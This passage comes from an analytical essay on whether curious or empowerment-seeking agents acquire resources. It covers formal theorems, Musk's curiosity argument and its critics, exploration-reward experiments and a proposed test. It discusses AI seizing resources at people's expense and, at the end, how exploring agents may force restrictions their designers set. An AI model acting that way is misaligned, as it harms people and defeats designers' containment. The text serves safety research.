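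The central concept is a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that may need some resources but gives them all back and also produces new ones. Theorem 1 concerns a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent. If some optimal plan leaves free the resources that the cheap lunch needs, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the region. This result is weak because equally good plans may take nothing. Under Theorem 2, if the new resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes something from the region.

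Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Let $u$ be the best result it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and $u'$ a result it can get with them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of region $i$. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

$$u'-u>\Delta_i.$$

The proof compares the worst that can happen if the agent takes the resources with the best that can happen if it does not. If it takes them, it gets utility $u'$ elsewhere and, at worst, the region ends up in its worst state. If it leaves them, it gets at most $u$ elsewhere and, at best, the region ends up in its best state. If the resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere from 100 to 130, the agent will take them when the region's best and worst states differ by at most 20 in utility. If they differ by 40, the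 theorem does not determine what the agent will do.

In the model, extra resources can only add to what the agent can do, so holding them never provokes anyone and guarding them uses no resources. The agent knows the consequences of all its actions. It is also outside the universe it acts on, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" defines a cheap lunch more strictly than its example of solar panels suggests. Solar panels take energy to build and later return it, but the definition requires every step to return all the resources used in that step, and a half-built panel has not yet returned any energy. The theorems therefore do not directly cover ordinary investment, in which an agent gives up resources now to have more later. An agent deciding whether equipment is worth the wait needs a separate calculation.

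The theorems also show only that the agent takes *something* from the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the broader claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", and they come closest to showing this in an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of $m$ cells, each containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

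If the agent gives a region no weight, and there are at least $m$ zeros elsewhere for it to change, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the region's cells. If it does give the region weight, at most one 0 remains there at the end. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked its original pattern of 0s and 1s would lose out. The example makes this outcome likely because burning a cell requires no resources and the agent values only 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not present their results as surprising. They aim to state the assumptions precisely enough for others to dispute them.

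### Whether the result covers an explorer

The agent in this model has nothing to learn because it already knows what every action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient. They suggest that a model of agents with limited abilities might reveal further convergent aims, such as acquiring computing power and "information about difficult-to-compute logical truths". Their theorems can't be applied to an agent that explores unless the model includes something the agent doesn't already know.

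An easy way to apply Theorem 2 to learning is to count each measurement as a resource, which the paper's broad definition allows. The theorem would then imply that an explorer takes a resource from any region whose measurements it needs. But that resource might be a photograph taken through a telescope, which leaves the region unchanged.

Changing the Bit Universe is more revealing. Suppose the agent values only learning what the cells originally contained, and each cell is equally likely to contain a 0 or a 1. Reading a cell uses energy but leaves the cell intact, while burning an unread cell gives the agent one unit of energy without revealing what the cell contained. The agent starts with no energy and 101 unread cells.

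If reading a cell takes 1 unit of energy, the agent burns one cell unread to read a second, then burns the second to read a third, and so on. It learns the contents of 100 cells and burns all but the last. If reading takes 4 units, it can learn the contents of only 25 cells, and it burns the other 76 unread for the energy to do so. Curiosity makes the agent read cells before burning them when it has enough energy, but it consumes the region either way. It would have no reason to burn anything if it had a plentiful supply of energy from elsewhere.

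An explorer therefore loses something it values when it consumes an unread region, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares's indifferent agent does not. The explorer has to compare this loss with what the region's matter would let it learn elsewhere, which resembles the comparison in Theorem 3 with bits as the units of utility. If the matter would let it learn 2,000 bits elsewhere, the explorer does better by taking it when the region holds 500 bits that it cannot record in time, but does better by leaving the region alone when it holds 3,000 such bits.

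Some regions also keep producing new facts, so the agent can never finish learning about them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning everything alive on a piece of land would therefore yield only about as much energy as the land receives from sunlight in ten days. An explorer interested in living things would be foolish to burn them for energy unless it was in a great hurry. But it might also want the sunlight, and covering the ground with solar panels would kill what grows there.

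### The bridging premises

To get from "the agent wants to learn" to "the agent will gather resources", one needs to add five premises:

1. More resources would let the agent learn faster, or learn things it otherwise could not.
2. Enough remains unknown to it.
3. It matters to the agent how soon it learns.
4. Acquiring the resources costs less than they return.
5. Nothing else in the agent's goals forbids or outweighs the acquisition.

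All five are often true of human research, which is probably why the conclusion seems natural. A laboratory that buys a faster gene sequencer usually has a backlog of samples, rivals who may publish first, and a grant that covers the price. But any of the five can fail. For example, building more telescopes would not help an agent that is waiting to examine Halley's comet up close when it returns in 2061. The agent could send a spacecraft to the comet sooner, but that might take more resources than it would give up to avoid the wait.

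Bostrom gives further cases in which acquiring resources does not benefit an agent. An agent without efficient ways of collecting resources, or of turning raw matter into useful equipment, may do better to keep what it has. One that arrives late may find that others already hold everything within reach. Even when resources would help, an agent may be able to get the observations it wants by renting a telescope for a night, without acquiring any equipment. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades with others only while trade yields more than taking by force, so whether it rents the telescope or seizes it depends largely on how strong it is compared with the owner.

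The fifth premise can hold even if the agent cares about what it would disturb, since by Theorem 3 a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs a limited concern. Information theory limits how much an explorer can gain, and that limit depends on what remains unknown.

### How much there is to learn

Suppose the agent wants to learn the value of a fixed unknown $X$ that has a finite number of possible values. Its initial uncertainty is the entropy $H(X)$. Let $h_t$ stand for everything it has done and observed up to step $t$, and $H(X\mid h_t)$ for the entropy of its beliefs at that point. The expected information gain from a step is the average fall in entropy during it. If the agent takes $T$ steps, each step begins with the uncertainty the previous one left, so the intermediate terms cancel:

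$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[H(X\mid h_{t-1})-H(X\mid h_t)\big]=H(X)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(X\mid h_T)\big]\le H(X).$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of a discrete unknown cannot be negative. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 boxes, its location has 10 bits of entropy. An agent cannot expect to learn more than 10 bits about the location, however much computing power it has.

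The limit applies to the average, so a single surprise can exceed it. An agent that gives a lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the result. If it then learns that the ticket has won, its new beliefs diverge from its old ones by almost 10 bits. But the agent cannot plan on such surprises, because its own beliefs imply that they are rare.

The entropy limit also applies only to how much an agent can learn about a fixed question, and does not limit the resources the agent uses to learn it. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a yes-or-no question, so Minsky's machine can learn at most 1 bit about it, but the machine might still use up the Earth in the attempt. An agent that values only information would do this if its research had no better use for the Earth.

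An agent may also never reach complete certainty. Suppose it wants to learn one bit, and each reading is right 90% of the time. The first reading yields 0.53 bits on average, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. All further readings together would add only 0.14 bits on average, but the next one would still be worth something. If the agent had to give up nothing for more readings, it would keep taking them, like Bostrom's machine that endlessly rechecks its 32 paperclips. It would stop if continuing meant giving up anything it valued at more than 0.14 bits.

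### When more equipment pays

A simple example shows how the amount left to learn affects the decision to acquire. An agent reads one unknown bit per step. It may first build devices, each of which takes 4 steps and multiplies its reading speed by 5, and it cannot read while it is building. With $k$ devices and $N$ bits to learn, it finishes after

$$4k+\left\lceil \frac{N}{5^k}\right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

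| Devices | Bits read per step | Steps to learn 10 bits | Steps to learn 1,000 bits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 204 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 48 |
| 3 | 125 | 13 | 20 |
| 4 | 625 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 21 | 21 |

An agent that wants to finish as soon as possible builds one device for 10 bits. With 6 bits or fewer, even one device saves no time. For 1,000 bits, the agent builds four, because a fifth would take 4 steps to build and save only 1 step of reading. For a million bits, it builds eight and finishes in 35 steps. Acquiring devices therefore saves time only up to a point, and that point rises with the number of unknown bits.

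The best number of devices rises slowly here because each device multiplies the speed of the ones before it. With many kinds of equipment, such as telescopes, each new device only adds to the total speed. If each device added 5 bits per step, the best number would be seven for 1,000 bits and about 220 for a million. The number of devices would then grow roughly with the square root of the number of unknown bits, so a very curious agent would need a great deal of equipment.

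The agent's need for equipment depends on how much work is left, which may have little to do with the number of bits. If a yes-or-no question takes 1,000 search steps to settle, and the devices speed up the search in the same way, the last column of the table applies unchanged. This is how Minsky's machine can need a lot of hardware to learn very little. If the machine didn't know how long the search would take, it would also have no clear point at which to stop building.

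If an agent cares only about how much it eventually learns, and nothing will interrupt it, it has no reason to build even one device, because it learns the same total in every row of the table. A purely curious agent might have no deadline, but an agent that wants information as a means usually does, since a flood forecast, for example, is useless after the flood.

A risk of destruction can act as a deadline, though. The agent described earlier has a 1% chance of being destroyed at each step. With 1,000 bits to learn and no devices, it reads 99 on average before something destroys it. With three devices it reads about 847. Three is now the best number, because building a fourth would expose the agent to four more steps of danger before it read anything. With 10 bits to learn, it does very slightly better with no devices.

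Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate would still keep expanding, even though gains far enough ahead are worth almost nothing to it now. Discounting shrinks the value of the resources a future launch would use by the same factor as the value of its gains, so a probe worth launching today would still be worth launching in 100 million years. This assumes that the agent will still have a use for what the probe brings back. If it only wants the answer to a fixed question, another probe is worthless once it has that answer, whatever its discount rate.

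### Where the limit fails

The entropy limit applies only if the unknown is fixed and has finite entropy. An unknown with infinitely many possible values can still have finite entropy. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the number of tosses could be any positive whole number, but its entropy is only 2 bits because large numbers are so unlikely. An endless row of hidden coins, by contrast, has infinite entropy. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine is in a similar position if we treat the digits it has not yet calculated as unknown, because it always has infinitely many left to calculate.

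Continuous quantities such as lengths also remove the limit, because there is always another decimal place to learn. They make each step more expensive as well. Suppose the agent's initial uncertainty about a length and the error in each measurement both follow bell curves of the same width. After $n$ independent measurements, it has gained

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+n)$$

bits. It needs 3 measurements to gain 1 bit, 15 to gain 2, and more than a million to gain 10. Each further bit multiplies the total number of measurements by about four. An agent that valued precision for its own sake would never run out of reasons to measure, and would need ever more time or equipment to make progress. Someone who wants the length in order to cut a shelf can stop at the nearest millimetre.

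New facts keep appearing in a changing world, so there may be no limit on the total an agent can learn, but there can still be a limit on the equipment it needs. If the world produces 100 new bits per step, the agent in the device example can keep up once it has three devices, with which it reads 125 bits per step. A fourth would help only to clear a backlog. The agent would need energy to run its devices for as long as it wanted to keep up, but it would have no reason to use more energy per step unless the world began to change faster.

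Objectives that reward coverage or prediction error have no entropy limit of this kind, but pursuing them indefinitely does not always require unlimited resources. An agent rewarded for prediction error would need only enough power to run itself and a screen showing random patterns. It would have a reason to acquire more resources if it could build a larger screen with more patterns to mispredict.

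### The claim that curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk has argued for nearly the opposite conclusion, that a sufficiently curious AI would be safe for humanity. In a July 2023 talk about his company xAI, he said the safest approach was to make an AI "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His reason, quoted in Shin (2023), *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that people were probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. In a later video, quoted in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, he called this his intuition and said such an AI would "probably foster humanity".

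This argument also depends on bridging premises: the agent must stay interested in people after studying them, studying them must not harm them, living people must teach it more than recordings or simulations would, and nothing it could make from the same matter can be more interesting than they are. Musk compares humanity with planets as they are now, but a superintelligence might compare humanity with what it could turn those planets into.

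In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives reasons to doubt each of these premises. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. Researchers have kept colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then moved on to crueller experiments once they knew. A curious AI might scan everyone, run simulations that need few resources, and have no further use for the original people, much as the explorer in the altered Bit Universe burns the cells it has read. Even an AI that preserved people might make half of them suffer as a control group.

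Alexander also doubts that training could produce the right kind of curiosity. Suppose developers reward an AI for exploring, and it ends up with the goal of knowing where every atom in the solar system is. It would uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons, as they had hoped. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one would be easy to know completely. An agent that maximised information gain about the solar system's *original* state would have no reason to do this, since removing the atoms would not tell it where they had been. Developers might struggle to tell which of the two goals an AI had until it was able to act on the difference.

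The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the resource argument against Musk. According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. This objection is strong if the agent always wants more truths and could find them faster with the resources people use, but much weaker if the agent has a fixed question that it can answer with what it already has. The supplement's argument is short and, like Musk's, does not state those premises.

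Musk's hope is most plausible if people keep doing new things, because the agent could then never finish studying them. But if there are always new facts to learn, the entropy limit gives the agent no point at which to stop learning. It could keep enough people alive to remain interested in them and still take the land where everyone else lives.

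## What agents trained to explore do

Researchers have trained many agents on exploration rewards, mostly in small simulated worlds. In most of these experiments, the agent seeks information, coverage or control for its own sake. The results could show whether an agent rewarded only for learning also gains control or gathers resources, but only if the agent was not also rewarded for control or resources and someone measured them. Few experiments meet both conditions, because most researchers wanted to know how well an agent explores and had no reason to measure what it gathered.

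### Agents rewarded for learning or surprise

The first agents of this kind were mathematical idealizations. In 2011 Laurent Orseau described entropy-seeking agents, which value observations they consider improbable. In 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described a knowledge-seeking agent, which values information gain. Aslanides built working versions of both and ran each 50 times, for 200 steps per run, in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, but these rewards added nothing to either agent's utility.

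When the agents' model treated every square as a separate unknown, the knowledge seeker visited 98.8% of the reachable squares on average, and two versions of the entropy seeker visited 86.9% and 72.7%. Aslanides also gave the agents a simpler model in which the only unknown was the dispenser's location. They then explored purposefully only until they found the dispenser. After that, the knowledge seeker wandered at random because it had nothing left to learn. The entropy seekers stayed on the dispenser because its irregular payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze.

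As a result, the entropy seekers collected more payouts than an otherwise identical agent that was trying to maximise them. Aslanides could not explain why the payout maximiser did so badly. The agent that valued information left the dispenser that the entropy seekers stayed beside. Someone who counted the payouts might conclude that the entropy seekers valued them, but those agents would have stayed just as readily beside a source of random signals that paid nothing.

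Agents can also learn to survive without being rewarded for it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, with prediction error as the only reward. They did not tell the agents when a game had ended, so dying just returned an agent to the beginning. The agents learned to avoid dying because they had seen the opening scenes many times and could already predict them.

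*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. The agents started in a corner and had to get past a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. Each agent maximised novelty, information gain, empowerment or a combination of the last two, for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The agent that maximised information gain discovered the most states, but it often died by sliding into the lava because it kept returning to the ice to learn where it would slide.

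The two results are compatible because death had different consequences in each experiment. In the video games, it took the agent somewhere boring, while in the grid world it ended only the current attempt, and the agent could keep learning in the next one. Death wasn't permanent in either experiment, so neither tested the earlier argument that an agent would protect itself to keep learning.

Information gain is hard to reward in practice. In theory, an agent rewarded this way should lose interest in the ice once it knows the odds of sliding each way. But Mantiuk and colleagues found that their agents often failed to separate uncertainty they could reduce from uncertainty they could not. The problem was clearest in a second set of agents, which learned their own representation of the world from images. When walls moved at random, the information-gain agent kept watching them and rarely reached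 the goal square.

The reward for these agents was based on comparing their belief about the current state before and after each new image. Each random move of a wall therefore gave them something new to find out, like the patterns on the screen in the earlier example. An experiment that uses this kind of reward partly tests how agents respond to noise.

### Agents rewarded for control

An agent that maximises empowerment has a direct reason to gain control. Its behaviour can therefore show whether a desire for control leads agents to accumulate resources, but not that curiosity leads to control.

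In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put empowerment maximisers in a world of blocks like Minecraft's. The world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. An agent could pick up, put down and destroy blocks, but carry only one at a time. The agent already knew exactly how the world worked. At each turn it took the action with the highest estimated empowerment. It made this estimate by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the different places where it could end up.

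The agents used the blocks differently depending on how they could move. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases to the upper levels. One that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. A flying agent dug out and destroyed the blocks in the middle of the world, since they were only in its way.

The one-block limit made hoarding impossible, but the flying agent's behavior still shows that empowerment is not a count of resources held. The flyer gained control by getting rid of material that the climbing agent used for stairs. Each agent also changed its world into one that offered more empowerment to itself than to the other agent. An agent can therefore leave others worse off by rearranging its surroundings, even if it keeps nothing.

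In another world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land. Within 50 turns it had typically picked up a block, carried it to the stream and used it as a bridge. Dying brought no penalty, but the agent still avoided touching the lava, because a dead agent cannot affect anything and so has no empowerment. Picking up the block is resource acquisition on a very small scale, as the agent took only the one block it needed and used it straight away.

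The empowerment maximiser in the lava-and-ice world did much less, staying in its starting state and never dying. Mantiuk and colleagues had it look only one step ahead, and it had three actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. Its empowerment on any square of firm floor was therefore at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. It rated untried squares lower, like the console with unknown wiring in the earlier example, so it had no reason to leave.

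An agent rewarded for both information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid, but the empowerment reward kept it away from the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there. It discovered more states per death than the agents with a single reward. The agents that learned from images showed the same pattern more weakly, and empowerment alone still did not get them through the bottleneck.

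Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested the more optimistic idea that an agent that seeks control will explore, because it must understand its world to control it. Their "curious" agent earned extra reward for observations it had difficulty compressing, which is closer to rewarding novelty than information gain. Their empowerment-inspired agent earned extra reward when knowing its action helped it predict the next observation. This reward is closer to effective than to potential empowerment.

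Both agents also earned a reward for completing a task, and a baseline agent earned only this reward. Exploration was therefore a way to complete the task as well as a source of reward. The table gives the number of steps, averaged over ten training runs, before each agent could reliably complete the task.

| Task | Baseline | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Go through three rooms to a goal | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
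| Take a key to a locked door, then reach a goal | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Find a key behind one door and use it to open another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The curious agent was significantly faster than the other two on the first task, and the empowerment-inspired agent was significantly faster on the third. The differences on the second task were significant only when Massari and colleagues left out one unusual run. So a reward for control can sometimes help an agent explore. The agents also learned to fetch keys, but they could not complete the tasks without one, so this is not evidence that exploring leads to accumulation.

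### An objective that rewards information and control together

One experiment did produce information gathering and control from a single objective. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent to minimise the entropy of the states it visits, the reverse of the coverage objective. A state includes things the agent cannot currently see, so the objective has to use the agent's beliefs about them.

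Let $q_t$ be the agent's belief about the state at step $t$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of its beliefs over $T$ steps. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar q)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(q_t)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q).$$

The first part is the agent's average uncertainty, which it can reduce by looking. The second measures how much its beliefs change over time, which it can reduce by stopping things from changing. Suppose a particle jumps at random among four squares, and the agent can freeze it. The scores below are in bits and exclude the first few steps.

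| What the agent does | Uncertainty | Change | Total entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores the particle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Watches it all the time | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Finds it and freezes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Watching the moving particle is no better than ignoring it, because the agent replaces uncertainty about the particle's position with certain knowledge of a position that keeps changing. The agent can lower the total only by freezing the particle, though finding it would be enough if it were already still. The objective therefore rewards both information and control by construction, so an agent that pursues both has not discovered that one leads to the other.

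Rhinehart and colleagues also trained an agent to maximize information gain about the current state. This objective gives the agent an incentive to leave the particle alone, because a moving particle provides up to 2 bits at every step, while a frozen one provides no further information.

The comparison used three worlds. In the first, five particles moved around one of two rooms, and the agent could see a small area around itself and freeze particles by tagging them. In the second, the agent stood in an arena and could turn and shoot approaching monsters. In the third, it shared a room with a bouncing box that it could stop or trap. The agents trained for 5 million steps and earned no reward for freezing, shooting or catching anything.

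The information-gain agent looked for moving objects and watched them, but generally did not interfere. In the arena, it turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the middle of its view. This is the closest these experiments come to directly testing whether seeking information leads to control, since the agent could have taken control but mostly did not. The test is limited because these objects were informative only while they moved. An agent that wanted to know what was inside an object would have had more reason to catch it.

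Agents with rewards based on the entropy objective found the objects and stopped them. One of the two best agents combined such a reward with information gain. It often trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest it did this because a moving box gave it more information. For the other agent, they kept only the change term, $-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the average so far, and dropped the uncertainty term to encourage exploration. Under that reward, ignoring the particle in the example scores as well as freezing it, so the entropy argument does not fully explain why this agent sought out particles.

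Rhinehart and colleagues compare their method to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that makes energy available for work by using information about gas molecules to sort them. They expect an agent like theirs to build up something equivalent to potential energy, which would connect information to resources as well as control. But they call the comparison informal, and they measured whether the agents stopped or destroyed objects, not whether the agents stored anything. They also warn that such an agent might learn to trap or destroy living things to make them predictable, which would be a serious harm even if the agent accumulated nothing.

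### Gathering materials in an open-ended game

The block world and the grid worlds gave agents little to collect, but Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, gives them much more. Players have to find food and water, and can gather wood, stone and other materials to build tools. A player who dies starts again with nothing in a new world.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 26 children and 24 adults play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. They trained one agent on a reward inspired by information gain, one on state entropy and one on game achievements such as gathering a material or making a tool. They measured the entropy, information gain and empowerment of the humans' and agents' play.

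People with higher entropy and empowerment had higher achievement scores, but information gain was less closely related to them. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues infer that seeking new states may be more useful early in exploration, and seeking control more useful later.

The empowerment measure rises partly because players have seen more of the game, and no one rewarded them for empowerment, so this is weak evidence that exploring makes people want control. Lidayan and colleagues sum empowerment over all states and assume that an untried action is equally likely to lead to any state. If there are many possible states, trying one action in a new state adds almost 1 bit to the total, even if the action does nothing. A player who visits more states will therefore tend to score higher on both entropy and empowerment.

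Lidayan and colleagues' measure of information gain has a different weakness, because it depends on how often a player has tried each action in each state. The first attempt to place a table without any wood counts as much as the first attempt that works, although the two may teach very different things. They suggest this is why information gain predicts success less well, since a player can score highly by trying many actions that have no effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about information gain in the strict sense.

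The players' goals could also explain why entropy, empowerment and achievements rise together. Most of the children and more than half of the adults had played Minecraft before, so they probably knew that wood and stone are useful. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who more often stated goals, such as getting a tree or mining "some stuff", had much higher achievement scores. Children who want to build a pickaxe will visit new places, gain new abilities and gather materials, whether or not curiosity motivates them.

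Some achievements involve gathering materials, but each achievement counts only once per episode. After the first piece of wood, a player gets no credit for collecting more unless the extra wood makes something new possible. Materials also affect the other measures, because the state includes the player's inventory. Picking up another stone can put the player in a new state and so raise entropy and total empowerment, much as adding coins to the purse did in the earlier example.

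A researcher could separate gathering from hoarding by counting the materials a player collects beyond what the remaining tools require. Lidayan and colleagues recorded the full state of the world at every step and published their data, so someone could do this for the human players without a new experiment. People who kept gathering stone after making everything they could from it might be hoarding, or they might be saving it for a use they hoped to discover.

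The agent trained with the reward inspired by information gain reached about as much empowerment, a measure of control, as the agent trained with the achievement reward, although its own reward did not include empowerment. But this measure is the same sum over states, so it may largely reflect how many states the agent visited. The agent trained to maximise entropy scored below the other two on every measure, including entropy, so an agent's reward can be a poor guide to what it achieves.

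Keller and colleagues tested their 24 intrinsic rewards in a faster version of the same game, among other environments, to find which kinds of exploration produce the most useful world models. An agent first explored for 5 million steps without task reward influencing its exploration or its world model. A separate policy then learned to earn achievements by practising inside that model. The best combination earned 51% as much as an agent trained on the task throughout, while many entropy and control rewards did no better than random exploration.

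Curiosity rewards did best overall, and simple prediction error did especially well in this game. An agent that had explored using a combination of short-term and long-term novelty scored 15.8 after another 500,000 steps of practice on the task. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

These results can be consistent with the finding that information gain tracks human achievements less well, because Lidayan and colleagues compared information gain with what people achieved while exploring, whereas Keller and colleagues measured what another policy could achieve afterwards. Curiosity can be an excellent way to prepare for a task without making the explorer pursue it. A model that helps a policy build tools probably came from an explorer that gathered some materials, but the scores do not measure whether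 the explorer gathered more than it used.

Learning can make a system better at acquiring resources when it, or another system using its model, later has a reason to do so. This supports the view that information is a form of power, but it does not show that the exploring system wanted the resources.

### An experiment that would separate curiosity from accumulation

None of the results above shows how many resources an agent collects when it is rewarded only for information gain and can take more than it needs. Empowerment does not measure this, because an agent may become more empowered by destroying resources. The correlation between entropy and empowerment also cannot show that one drive causes another. A direct test would keep the reward fixed and vary whether resources help the agent learn.

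The experiment could use a small grid with several boxes, each containing an already tossed coin. The agent earns reward only for information gain about how the coins landed, so each box is worth 1 bit. Fifty batteries and fifty pebbles lie around the grid. They are equally easy to reach, and the agent can carry as many as it likes. It knows from the start where they are and what they do, so picking one up teaches it nothing. It has enough time to visit every box.

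| World | Use of a battery | Batteries needed for the highest reward |
|---|---|---:|
| 10 open boxes | None | 0 |
| 10 locked boxes | Opens one box, then runs out | 10 |
| 100 locked boxes | Opens one box, then runs out | All 50 |

The pebbles control for accidental pickups, because an agent with nothing left to learn may act at random, as Aslanides's knowledge seeker did. The main result would be the number of batteries the agent takes minus the number of pebbles it takes. The researcher should also record how many batteries the agent takes after opening the last box and how many it never uses.

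If the bridging premises are right, the agent should take about as many batteries as pebbles when the boxes are open, about ten more batteries than pebbles when ten boxes are locked, and as many batteries as it can find when a hundred boxes are locked. This would show that curiosity leads an agent to acquire resources when they help it learn, and that the amount it acquires depends on how much remains unknown. If the agent took forty more batteries than pebbles when the boxes were open, something besides the batteries' use for learning would have to explain it.

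The first trials should use batteries that always work, so that caution is not mistaken for hoarding. If one battery in ten failed, the agent would need about eleven on average to open ten boxes, and it might sensibly carry a few more. As a control, a second agent should earn reward for holding batteries in the world with open boxes. If even that agent collected none, the curious agent's failure to collect them would mean only that the training had not worked.

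The researcher should also test both an agent that calculates information gain exactly and one that approximates it with a neural network. The second agent might earn reward for a growing pile of batteries because the pile looks new, even though it teaches the agent nothing about the coins. If the second agent collected more batteries than the first, that would show that the approximation was responsible, rather than curiosity about the coins.

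A final version would train an agent in the world with a hundred locked boxes and then move it to the world with open boxes. An agent that plans from its reward should stop collecting batteries, because it no longer needs them. One that has learned a habit might keep collecting them, like the agent in Thorstad's example that collected keys and ignored the chests.

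## Whether exploring leads agents to test restrictions

A restriction is a limit that an agent's designers, or other people, have placed on what it may do or reach. The locked boxes in the battery experiment are not restrictions in this sense, because nobody objects if the agent opens them. Someone who fears that an exploring agent will "test" its restrictions could mean any of three things. The agent might run into them without looking for them, as a robot vacuum cleaner runs into chair legs. It might find out where they lie, as a night watchman does when he tries every door and leaves the locked ones shut. Or it might get past them, as a burglar does when he forces a locked door.

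The exploration objectives reward these acts differently. An agent that moves at random will run into limits without any reward for doing so. A count bonus rewards pushing on a closed door at first, because the agent has not yet tried that action there, but the bonus shrinks with every push. Visit entropy does not reward the push, since the agent is still in the same room afterwards. Information gain rewards finding out where a limit lies if the agent did not already know. Getting past the limit can raise coverage and control, but it earns information gain only if the agent has something to learn by doing it.

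### A locked door

Suppose an agent can reach four rooms. One of them has a door that leads to 20 more rooms, whose contents the agent already knows. The door is locked with probability ½, but the agent can force it open if it is locked. The agent's movements never fail, and it looks far enough ahead to count every room it could reach. It pursues one objective for its own sake.

Trying the handle gives a learner 1 bit, whether or not the door opens. If the door is locked, forcing it is worth nothing more to the learner, which already knows what is behind it. A coverage seeker would gain 20 new rooms. For a control seeker, forcing the door raises empowerment, the measure of control, from $\log_2 4=2$ to $\log_2 24\approx4.58$. The gain is

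$$\log_2\frac{24}{4}\approx2.58\text{ bits}.$$

The control seeker has this gain as soon as the door is open and need not go through it.

The gain in control depends on a ratio, so it is larger for an agent that starts with fewer rooms. An agent that started with 400 rooms would gain only 0.07 bits from the same door. A more tightly confined control seeker therefore has more reason to break out. A coverage seeker that counts new rooms would gain 20 however many rooms it started with.

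An agent that tries a door repeatedly may be trying to find out whether it is locked, not to get in. Suppose the handle sticks a quarter of the time even when the door is unlocked. A learner's first try gives it 0.55 bits of information on average. If the door stays shut, a second try gives 0.45 bits on average, and after another failure a third gives 0.21. The learner keeps trying the handle because it is still unsure whether the door is locked, and loses interest as its uncertainty shrinks.

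Now suppose the agent does not know which of the 20 rooms contain lamps. Each room has an even chance of containing one, so there are 20 bits to learn. The agent now has a reason to force the door, but an accurate floor plan showing the lamps would give it the same information.

| What the agent does | Learner | Coverage seeker | Control seeker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tries the handle and finds the door locked | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
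| Forces the door, knowing what is behind it | 0 | 20 rooms | 2.58 bits |
| Forces the door and looks round, not knowing what is behind it | 20 bits | 20 rooms | 2.58 bits |
| Reads the floor plan instead | 20 bits | 0 | 0 |

A designer can often keep an agent that seeks information out of a room by telling it what the room contains. This wouldn't work on an agent that seeks coverage or control, because physical access has no such substitute. The information must also be available elsewhere, and the agent must trust it. A floor plan doesn't help if it is kept inside the room, or if the agent suspects that the designer drew it to keep the agent out.

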